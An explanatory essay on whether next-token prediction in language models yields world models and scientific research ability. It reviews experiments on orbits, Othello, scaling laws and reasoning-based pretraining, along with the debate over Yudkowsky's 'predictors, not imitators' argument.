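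The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the system's state and determine its future path. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state, and further trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the copies should have treated systems in similar states alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. For comparison, the researchers used an "oracle", a simple learner that was given the true state.

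They also trained the model to predict the force on a planet, then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. When they applied the same procedure to the oracle's answers, it recovered Newton's law every time.

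Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which had surely seen Newton's law in training. For each of five solar systems, the models received the positions and ten true force values, with no hint that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. The sample was small, and the test is weak evidence about base models because all three models had gone through reinforcement learning.

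Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a predictor may learn an incomplete model of the system behind its data. The researchers trained several networks on lists of moves, and the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when they trained a network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, but the network can compute the legal moves from the list of past moves each time. The prediction training still helped with other questions about the board. After the same further training, the pretrained transformer was right about which player had more tiles 96% of the time, and one without pretraining was right 75% of the time. MIT's *Can large language models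 figure out the real world?*, an article on the study, reports that the models formed realistic representations of the simplest systems but that this ability declined quickly as the systems grew more complex.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as a random vector inside the network, so neighbouring positions are at first no more related than distant ones. When they examined the released model, a circular orbit in real space appeared as four blurred clusters in the network's internal coordinates. Without accurate distances, a model can't compute a force that depends on them.

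They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the predictions more accurate. But when the network could see 100 past positions, it still learned the properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, rather than Newton's law. It computed forces accurately only when the researchers limited it to two positions, which are enough in principle to determine the next one under Newton's mechanics. The table gives the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) between quantities they read from inside the network and the true values.

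| Past positions available | Fit for forces | Fit for properties of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The network that predicted better had the less Newtonian model, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than working from two points. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for scientific understanding. But the axes of an ellipse are real hidden properties of an orbit, so the network had still inferred causes of the data at one level of description. The result counts against the claim that accurate prediction leads to the deepest explanation, but not against the weaker claim that it leads to some model of what produced the data.

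Newton's law was also of little use for prediction in this experiment. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so ellipses were exactly right and a force law couldn't have improved the predictions. Real planets disturb each other's orbits. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus departed from its expected path, and a perfect predictor of records containing such departures would have to account for them. The force on a planet also depends on its mass, but the data contained little information about mass, because a planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by repeating the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model still didn't recover the law.

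Research writing also differs from a list of positions because physicists write about forces. A predictor of physics papers is penalized whenever it gives a low probability to a correct statement about a force, so it is directly rewarded for modelling forces. This makes it more plausible that a perfect predictor of human text would have to capture the established explanations. However, the predictor is not directly rewarded for explanations that nobody has written down yet, and a new discovery might depend on such an explanation.

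### Evidence of models inside text predictors

Some predictors do form internal models of what their input describes. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on Othello moves, whose internal activity contained a readable representation of the board. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites it as evidence that world representations can emerge from predicting sequences. It also proposes that further training on records of actions and their results would improve a language model's predictions of what actions do. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists other findings, including representations of geographical coordinates and basic physical concepts inside language models. It also lists failures to track changing states and to reason through several causal steps.

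These findings depend on probes, simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to read out a quantity such as a position on a board. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the information and measuring how much the predictions worsen.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested three base models from the Qwen3 family. They placed fruits at random on a hidden grid and gave the model a list of 48 to 80 fruits from a walk in which each step went to a neighbouring square. The text didn't describe the grid, and the placement changed with every prompt, so the model couldn't have memorised it in training. Yet a probe could identify neighbouring fruits from the model's internal activity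 far more accurately than chance.

A model could have the map without being able to use it. Matsutani and colleagues showed the models a few pairs illustrating a move, such as two steps to the right, then asked which fruit that move would reach from a new starting fruit. Lepori and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that both open and commercial models fail at this. When Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 solved examples, each from a different random placement, accuracy rose for all three models on all five grid shapes they tried. The probe could read the map about equally well with and without the examples, but the examples changed the map's location in the network's internal space. Removing the map damaged predictions more than removing random information of the same size, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. This comparison rules out general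 damage as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the map matters more than other information relevant to the task.

This is good evidence that training on text can produce a system that infers new hidden structure, which the hidden-cause argument requires. It also means that a base model's failure on a question doesn't show that it lacks the relevant internal model. Solved examples from other settings also improved results on Othello, web tasks and the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the gap between having a representation and using it isn't limited to the fruit-grid task.

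## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Predicting a text may take more ability than writing it did, if prediction requires working back from the words to what caused them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023). He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He replied that the model is learning to predict, which means giving a high probability to the particular text that somebody wrote, whereas an imitator can produce any plausible text.

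### Hashes and prime factors

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Some web pages list hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. The writer of such a page started with the text and computed the hash, but a predictor sees the hash first and has to find the text. If the text is eight random lower-case letters, there are 26^8 (about 209 billion) possibilities, and a predictor that can't reverse the function has a loss of about 26 nats. A predictor with enough computing power could hash every candidate, keep the one that matches, and have almost no loss.

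Let f be the hash function, y the hash and x a text that produces it. The best possible prediction is

P(x | y) = P(x) / Σ P(x′), where the sum runs over every x′ with f(x′) = y

Several texts can share a hash, so a perfect predictor would have to find all of them and weigh each by how likely people are to write it. A commenter made this point in *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an earlier discussion that Yudkowsky joined.

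Yudkowsky also imagines a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Suppose the author picks two different two-digit primes at random and always prints the smaller one first. The author picks 53 and 59, multiplies them, and prints "3127, 53, 59". The predictor sees 3127 and must predict the next number. It can divide 3127 by successive primes until the sixteenth, 53, divides it exactly and gives 59. A predictor that recognises the format but can't factor might spread its probability evenly over the 20 primes that could come first, for a loss of 3.0 nats.

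There are 210 possible pairs, so each line contains ln 210, or 5.35 nats, of real uncertainty. As with the figures in the trial report, the order doesn't affect a perfect predictor's total loss, but it changes the work the predictor has to do.

| Order of the line | Perfect predictor's loss on the product | Its loss on the factors | Computation after the first entry or entries |
|---|---|---|---|
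| 53, 59, 3127 | 0 | 5.35 nats | One multiplication |
| 3127, 53, 59 | 5.35 nats | 0 | Factoring |

With primes of 300 digits, the writer still does only one multiplication, which takes a laptop well under a millisecond. Trying every smaller prime would take the predictor about 10^297 divisions. Faster methods exist, but no publicly known one would finish in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to manage this. He argues that a predictor may need far more ability than the writer did.

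He contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. Such a network could produce a convincing list of hashes by choosing the texts first. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that if the network had to complete a beginning someone else had chosen, its task would be even harder than next-token prediction. The writer's advantage in these examples therefore comes from choosing the factors before the product. A perfect predictor that samples a list from scratch doesn't have this advantage, because it has to produce each hash before the text.

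### Results, polished text and other people's mistakes

Sometimes the writer has information that a predictor couldn't get from any amount of computing. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of papers and news reports, whose writers only have to record what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. A weak predictor might guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together. To do better, a predictor has to learn which patients develop a fever and when, which amounts to a theory of the disease that the doctors may not have.

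Writers can also take more time than a predictor has. Yudkowsky points out that someone might spend an hour writing a rap battle, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. Readers objected that people also rap on the spot. The comparison works better for mathematics, where a lemma that took a year to find may occupy one line of the proof.

Predicting someone's mistakes can be harder than making them. Suppose a pupil's homework shows that she forgets to carry the one about 80% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. For 47 + 38, a perfect predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to her usual mistake, 75, and 0.2 to the right answer, 85. To do this, it has to be able to add correctly and to reproduce her error. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself.

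| Text | What the writer had | What unlimited computing would give the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, then its text | The text | The text, if few plausible texts share the hash |
| A product, then its factors | The factors | The factors |
| Results of a new experiment | The measurements | Whatever earlier text implies about them |
| A passage polished for days | Time and discarded drafts | The odds of each good version |
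| A pupil's mistake | Her own way of adding | The odds of each answer |

In each case, the predictor must predict something before it has what the writer used to produce it. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, argued that this difficulty depends on the order of the text. If a text listed every step of a process in the order they happened, a predictor would only need to do as well as the process itself. But writers often give an outcome before the events that led to it, as in the abstract of the trial report.

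### What the objective rewards and what training reaches

These examples support the claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but they don't show that training will produce superhuman ability. In the earlier discussion, Yudkowsky himself attributed any limit on a system's intelligence to the training procedure, because the loss itself imposes no realistic limit.

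Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, agrees that the objective doesn't stop at the human level but rejects one of Yudkowsky's arguments for it. Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input. With no limit on performance, predicting the signals from a retina would require as much understanding of the universe as predicting the internet. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that children learn addition partly because it helps them predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is".

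Kulveit argues that comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires stating a level of performance for each. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is harder than predicting one's senses well enough to live an ordinary life, but this isn't very informative. At GPT-4's level the comparison fails, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 can't live a human life. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit still called the comparison a "type error", noting that a phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, but this doesn't make it more intelligent. In a later exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky's defenders took "being an actual human" to mean a level of ability. On that reading, his conclusion holds and Kulveit's objection applies only to the wording.

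Christiano's objection is more important for research. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the message and moves at random wins a third of the time. We can therefore infer little about a player who is far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect play, and the same is true of prediction.

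One sceptical commenter made a similar point about networks, arguing that nothing shows that real architectures of realistic size, trained on realistic amounts of text, could come close to perfect prediction. A defender replied that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed they would, and that a system could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky assumed perfection, but it gives no evidence about how far training will go, which was the sceptic's question.

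Whether partial progress lowers the loss probably matters more than how hard the perfect answer is. A network that has worked out half of a hash function still can't recover the text, so training barely pushes it to learn the other half. With the bat farmers, each regularity the network finds improves its predictions a little. Kulveit adds that networks and brains both have limited resources and do best to use them where they reduce error most. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word a person makes up. Kulveit thinks such a mind would be far beyond superintelligence and that a bounded system would devote few resources to the task. Perfect prediction as defined here doesn't require that ability, unless the preceding text contains enough information to justify the 20%.

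Christiano also asked whether a model's most useful thinking is what it does internally to predict people or the human reasoning it reproduces. For example, a model could predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it could predict what a person would say while reasoning through the question step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expects a perfect predictor to be capable enough not to need the copied steps, apart from the little extra computation they provide. But he expects AI to transform the economy well before prediction is perfect, so a model that helps with research might still depend heavily on human ways of reasoning.

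### Errors that build up in a model's own text

Yann LeCun argued, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that even very accurate next-token prediction doesn't make a model good at writing long texts. Suppose that each sampled token has a probability e of taking the text outside the range of acceptable answers, and that the text never recovers. The chance that n tokens stay acceptable is then (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 5,000-token paper has about a 0.7% chance of staying acceptable to the end.

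A commenter who agreed with LeCun gave the example of a model writing chess analysis. At some point it writes that a queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the model is then continuing a text unlike any in its training data. It goes on as if the false statement were true, and its later moves get worse.

This argument doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, which makes and corrects mistakes at the same rates as humans. For imperfect models, its weak point is the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose a model makes an error on one token in a thousand, but after an error has a 2% chance per token of getting back on track. The share of its text that is off track then levels off at about 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02), or 5%.

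Other commenters proposed a test: if errors only accumulate, a model that plays several chess games in a row should get steadily worse until its output is gibberish. They also pointed out that models usually cope with prompts, even though prompts differ from the training text. The commenter who had raised the chess example replied that ChatGPT almost never found its own illegal moves, even when he asked whether a move was legal. That was an informal report about a system from early 2023, but a low training loss still doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from a mistake that no person would make.

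### What follows for research

Taken literally, perfect prediction would require computing power that no human has, since some text on the internet can be predicted well only by factoring large numbers or reversing hashes. It would also require solving mathematical problems that people haven't yet solved. Suppose a paper by reliable mathematicians begins "We settle the conjecture, which is", and the next word is "true" or "false". If mathematicians who make such announcements are right 98% of the time, a perfect predictor assigns 98% probability to the correct word. The answer follows from the axioms, so a predictor with unlimited computing power can find it.

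Earlier text may not determine the result of an experiment. In the earlier discussion, Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and then giving it titles and dates from 2020. Another participant replied that if researchers discover a new species of bacteria in 2020, nothing written before 2010 describes it, and nobody could derive its properties from first principles. The model might instead write a fictional paper that someone could have written in 2010. Others answered that a good enough reasoner could still infer some things. Charles Darwin saw an orchid with a very long nectar tube and predicted a moth with a tongue to match, which naturalists later found. Inferring even some of the results would lower the model's loss.

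Both sides can be right, because a perfect predictor needs to give the right odds on a result but doesn't need to know the result. The May 2026 essay *implications of predicting the next token* makes the same point with the example of predicting a character's name that appeared only before the start of the text the model can see. Training then rewards a calibrated guess based on the other names and the story. The essay notes that other prediction problems range from continuing a teenager's repetition of one word to reversing SHA-256, a standard hash function.

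The right odds on experiments would still be very useful. A laboratory could use a predictor that took account of everything published to choose which of ten compounds to try first, even if the predictor couldn't identify the one that works. Researchers test how good real models' odds are by having the models forecast the results of experiments.

### Letting a model think before it predicts

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do on one token. Several methods relax this limit by letting the model write out reasoning before it predicts. Quiet-STaR (2024) trained a model to write a short rationale at each token and rewarded rationales that improved its prediction of the following text. These methods use reinforcement learning, but they reward the prediction of existing text, so they are more relevant to text predictors than training on checked answers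 is.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already had some training in reasoning. The training text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, and a small model filtered out the easily predicted tokens. At each remaining position, the model being trained wrote eight trains of thought, each ending in a guess at the next token. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the text and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on 200 held-out samples, with positions grouped by how uncertain the original model was.

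| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no thinking | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, thinking first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, thinking first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Thinking made the model's predictions far worse until it was trained to use thinking for prediction, presumably because its earlier training had taught it to solve problems, not to guess the next word of a text. After the new training, its predictions with thinking were three to four percentage points better than direct predictions and matched those of a version of the original model more than twice its size. The gain is small for the amount of extra computation, and the test covers only mathematics.

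The reward also differs from the training loss in that it favours a single best guess over the true odds. In the mouse example, a model that always guesses "slower" earns 0.60 on average, while one that guesses each outcome as often as it occurs earns only 0.46 (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that did perfectly on this reward would therefore not be a perfect predictor.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that avoids this problem:

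reward = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the probability that the model gives after thinking, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives without thinking. If a thought corrects the slightly inaccurate probabilities in the mouse example to the true ones, the average reward is 0.09 nats, equal to the reducible loss that the thought removed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove in general that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss.

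Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, giving a reward at one randomly chosen token per document. The model's average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After all the models received the same further training, the gap was smaller, with scores of 42.5% for the method and 39.9% for ordinary training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four choices per question, the score before further training rose only from 25.3% to 28.3%, and guessing gives 25%. A 12-billion-parameter model improved much more on average, from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its scores fell on two of the mathematics tests. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also criticise reinforcement pre-training for starting from a model that could already reason, which makes it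 unclear whether reinforcement pre-training helps base models.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the idea from single tokens to whole answers. The model writes out its reasoning, then receives a reward based on the probabilities it gives the tokens of a reference answer, such as their average. This allows training on questions whose answers no program can check.

In all of these methods, thinking adds computation but no new observations. A model could use it to try the sixteen divisions that find 53 in 3127, or to work through a derivation that a paper left out. For a new experiment, thinking can at best help the model assign each possible result the probability that the earlier text supports.

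## How much research-relevant tokens count in the training loss

Training lowers a model's average loss over all the tokens in its training text, and few of those tokens depend on research. A research-relevant token is one that a model can predict well only by knowing or working out the research that the text reports, such as the relapse count in the trial report or the lemma that makes a proof work. If these tokens are rare enough, a model that lacks research ability could have almost the same average loss as one that has it. This can be true of real models, though not of a perfect predictor, and it affects any forecast that infers a model's abilities from its loss.

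### Share times saving

Let f be the share of tokens that are research-relevant and s the average number of nats that a model saves on each of them when it learns to predict them better. Then

change in average loss = f × s

Suppose that one token in 100,000 is research-relevant and that the model's loss on each of these tokens falls by 3 nats. This is a large improvement, since it multiplies the probability of the right token by about 20, for instance from 4.5% to 90%. Yet the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00001 × 3, or 0.00003 nats.

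By the Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's compute and splitting the increase optimally between parameters and tokens cuts the model's reducible loss of 0.247 nats by a tenth, or about 0.025 nats. The improvement on research-relevant tokens lowers the loss by about one eight-hundredth as much, or about one six-hundredth with the constants from the 2024 re-fit. The table shows how the result changes with the share of research-relevant tokens, using the original constants and a saving of 3 nats throughout.

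| Share of tokens | Fall in average loss | Compared with doubling compute | Extra compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 nats | 1/8 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003 nats | 1/80 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1/800 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000003 nats | 1/8,000 | 0.008% |

A change of 0.00003 nats would also be hard to detect. Suppose two models' losses on the same token typically differ by about 0.5 nats in either direction. Over a test set of 10 million tokens, chance alone would shift the average difference by about 0.00016 nats, five times the 0.00003-nat change.

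The same formula limits what a low average loss can guarantee. If the average reducible loss is ε, the reducible loss on a group of tokens with share f could be as high as ε/f. With a share of 1 in 100,000, the 0.009 nats that the Direct Approach required for a paper would allow up to 900 nats on each research-relevant token, which is too high to be a useful limit. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 nats on these tokens would require an average reducible loss of one millionth of a nat. Under the scaling law, this would take between 10^29 and 10^35 times Chinchilla's compute, depending on the constants. So if real models learn to predict research well, they will do so long before their average loss is low enough to guarantee it.

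### How large the share might be

Research-relevant tokens count for more in the training loss when more of the training text is scientific and when more of the tokens in a scientific paper depend on its finding. Developers of the strongest commercial models generally don't publish the mix of their training text, but some open projects do. In The Pile, an open collection of English text from 2020, papers from PubMed Central and arXiv, together with abstracts from PubMed, make up about 26% of the mix. Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, drew 2.5% of its training text from arXiv. Neither figure includes the science in books and on ordinary web pages.

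Any estimate of how many of a paper's tokens depend on its finding is a rough guess. In the trial report, the finding determines a word in the title, the relative risk in the abstract, the relapse counts and perhaps a few words in the discussion, and the model can copy most later mentions. If ten of a paper's 5,600 tokens depend on the finding, that is 1 in 560 of the tokens in papers. Such tokens then make up about 1 in 22,000 of all training tokens if 2.5% of the text is papers, and about 1 in 2,100 if 26% is. With papers at 2.5%, a share of 1 in 100,000 would correspond to about two such tokens per paper.

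The number could be much higher in mathematics, where each step of a proof may depend on seeing why the next one works. But a model can't save 3 nats on every token that depends on a finding, since much of the loss on a result is irreducible where it first appears. Even if it saved 3 nats on all ten tokens in every paper, the average loss would fall by only 0.00013 nats in the 2.5% mix and 0.0014 nats in the 26% mix. Those reductions are 1/190 and 1/18 of the gain from doubling compute.

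Over a single paper, the same ten tokens add up to 30 nats. A slow human judge could miss up to 88 nats, so a model could fail on all ten tokens and still pass the Direct Approach's test.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the share-times-saving calculation to everything a model learns. They suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or hasn't. They expect a well-trained model to first learn the quanta that lower the loss most. In the simplest version, every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on each token where it is needed, so the order depends only on how often each one is needed.

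Suppose that the k-th quantum in this order helps on a share p_k of tokens, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + …)

Each skill the model lacks adds to the average loss by the share of tokens that require the skill, times the loss the skill would save on each of those tokens. Suppose the shares follow a power law, with p_k proportional to 1/k^(1+α) for the k-th most common skill, and the savings per token are similar. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, the loss from the missing ones is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This would explain how average loss can fall along a smooth curve even if the model acquires each skill suddenly.

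In one artificial task, a network had to learn 500 subtasks, each with its own set of three positions in a string of 100 bits. For each subtask, the network had to learn whether the bits in those positions added up to an odd or even number. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, with the more frequent subtasks generally dropping first, while the average loss fell smoothly.

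For language models the evidence is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, open base models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens from The Pile. Average loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, except for the largest model, which didn't fit the curve. They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that pushed the network's parameters in similar directions. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

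If we take the model at face value, we can calculate where a rare skill would come in the order of learning and what fraction of the reducible loss would remain after it was learned. The table gives both results, calculated once with the Pythia exponent and once with 0.34, the Chinchilla law's exponent for parameters, which comes from a fit that includes an irreducible loss floor.

| How often text calls for the skill | Place in the order (0.083) | Loss remaining | Place in the order (0.34) | Loss remaining |
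|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | about 4,000th | 48% | about 2,100th | 6% |
| 1 token in a billion | about 20 millionth | 24% | about 2 millionth | 0.6% |

If research were a single skill that helped on one token in 100,000, a model would learn it while plenty of reducible loss remained. But if the same tokens belonged to 10,000 unrelated specialisms, each would help on only one token in a billion, and the model would learn them much later. So when a model learns to do research depends on how much the specialisms have in common. The number of examples also matters, and even a small share of a large dataset can contain many. At a share of 1 in 100,000, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would include 14 million research-relevant tokens, or 1,400 for each of the 10,000 specialisms.

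Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training text. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. Most tokens they examined improved gradually over several model sizes, so either each token draws on many skills or learning isn't discrete. The order of learning may also depend on the training method. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way of adjusting a network. Developers generally train language models with adaptive methods, which rescale the adjustments, so models might learn rare skills sooner than frequency alone implies.

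### What the average hides

A later paper, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), looks for sudden improvements inside smooth loss curves without deciding in advance which skills to look for. It groups examples whose losses fall at the same time. Because one example may need several skills, it also splits each example's loss into parts that belong to different directions of change in the network's parameters. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by total loss separated the digit positions, but only the split loss also revealed the skill of carrying. Learning to carry had lowered the loss on every example that needed a carry, but the model had learned other things at other times, which obscured the effect in the total loss.

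A model's average loss can also be low even if its loss on some tokens never improves. For the Pythia models, tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits accounted for most of the average. A loss of 10 bits means the model gave the actual token a probability of about one in a thousand. Many of these high-loss tokens are probably unpredictable for any model, like the name of a new character in a story.

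*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens while continuing to train TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. It measured the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but most of the improvement came from the 26% of tokens whose loss fell notably. Another 51% had a low loss from the start, 11% kept a high loss, and for 12% the loss rose.

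They then trained only on tokens that looked worth learning. To find them, they trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. For each token in the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. A large difference suggests that the token is predictable but the model hasn't learned it yet. They kept the 60% of tokens with the largest differences and ignored the loss on the rest. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and average accuracy over nine tests.

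| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama before further training | 2.9% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| After ordinary training on the web pages | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| After training on the selected tokens | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |

These are all scores for base models, trained without reinforcement learning. Accuracy followed the loss on selected tokens more closely than the loss on all tokens. The researchers checked five points in training and report that accuracy and the loss on selected tokens are related by a power law, and that the tokens they left out had a negative effect on accuracy. On a separate set of mathematical problems, training on selected tokens lowered the loss substantially, while ordinary training had much less effect.

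Much of the gain, though, came from the reference model, whose training text included problems written by GPT models. Those problems were probably more similar to the tests than web pages are. When Lin and colleagues used a reference model trained only on the web pages, the average score over six tests rose from 21.5% to at most 24.8%. Selecting tokens therefore works much better when someone already has good examples of the skill. The experiment also tested school and competition mathematics, in a small model that could do little of either, so it supports a general point about averages but doesn't measure how research-relevant tokens behave.

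The evidence connecting loss with test scores is limited. Barnett and Besiroglu listed the relationship between cross-entropy loss and benchmark results as a subject for future research. Among models of different sizes trained in similar ways on similar text, those with lower loss generally score higher, which is why forecasters use loss. The relationship is weaker when the training text or method changes. For instance, in the experiments by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, training with thoughts raised scores much more than ordinary training on the same text did.

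### Adding text that has nothing to do with science

When Barnett presented the Direct Approach, a reader asked what would happen if AI companies had already trained on all the scientific papers they could get, so that any further data was mostly unscientific. The average loss might keep falling as papers became a smaller part of the mix, while the models became no better at science. The scaling law accounts for the number of tokens but not their quality, so a forecast based on it would still predict progress.

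Suppose that papers make up 2.5% of the text and that the reducible loss is 0.30 nats per token on papers and 0.25 on everything else. If more web text lowers the loss on everything else to 0.20 without helping on papers, the average reducible loss falls from 0.251 to 0.203 nats per token. By the Direct Approach's formula, these averages mean that an ideal judge would need 8.7 tokens to identify the model instead of 7.0, an apparent improvement of nearly a quarter. On papers, the judge would still need only 5.9 tokens.

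Adding easily predicted text, such as legal boilerplate, to both the training and test sets could lower the average loss without any learning. Comparing losses on a fixed test set avoids this effect, but research-relevant tokens still count little in the average if the test set contains few of them.

Barnett largely accepted this kind of criticism. He used DeepMind's law because he had no scaling laws for better data. He said he would like the forecast to include how loss scales when models train on scientific tasks, and he hoped others would update the method once those measurements existed. A scaling law for papers alone would remove the distortion from web text, but it would still average over all the tokens in each paper, of which perhaps one in 560 depends on the finding. Loss on papers could therefore also fall mainly because the model was learning the style and conventions of scientific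 writing.

### Whether research reuses ordinary reasoning

The calculation so far assumes that a model learns research ability only from research-relevant tokens. Those who think that perfect prediction implies research ability can reply that most of the reasoning in research also appears in ordinary text. A model practises division on recipes and sports results, and weighing evidence on court reports and detective novels. If research mostly combines such skills, all text that exercises them counts, and its share is far larger than 1 in 100,000.

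The quantization model in its original form can't represent this reply, because it treats skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend it to skills that build on one another. They derive that the time a model takes to learn a skill is roughly

time ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the model has already learned. Their example is a network that has to compute x⁸. Learning this directly may be hard, but once the network can square a number, it can square three times. A research skill that appears on one token in 100,000 could therefore arrive as early as one that is 100 times more common, if the skills the model already has make it 100 times easier.

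Minniti and colleagues tested the idea on logic puzzles made from bits. In one experiment, a network learned 32 tasks, each combining its own calculation with one shared by all the tasks. On one task they examined closely, the loss fell partway when the network learned the task's own calculation, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the shared one. In another experiment, each advanced task could build on a simpler one. When the two kinds were nearly equally common in the training data (a ratio of 1.1 to 1), the network learned the simpler tasks first. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently without using the simpler ones.

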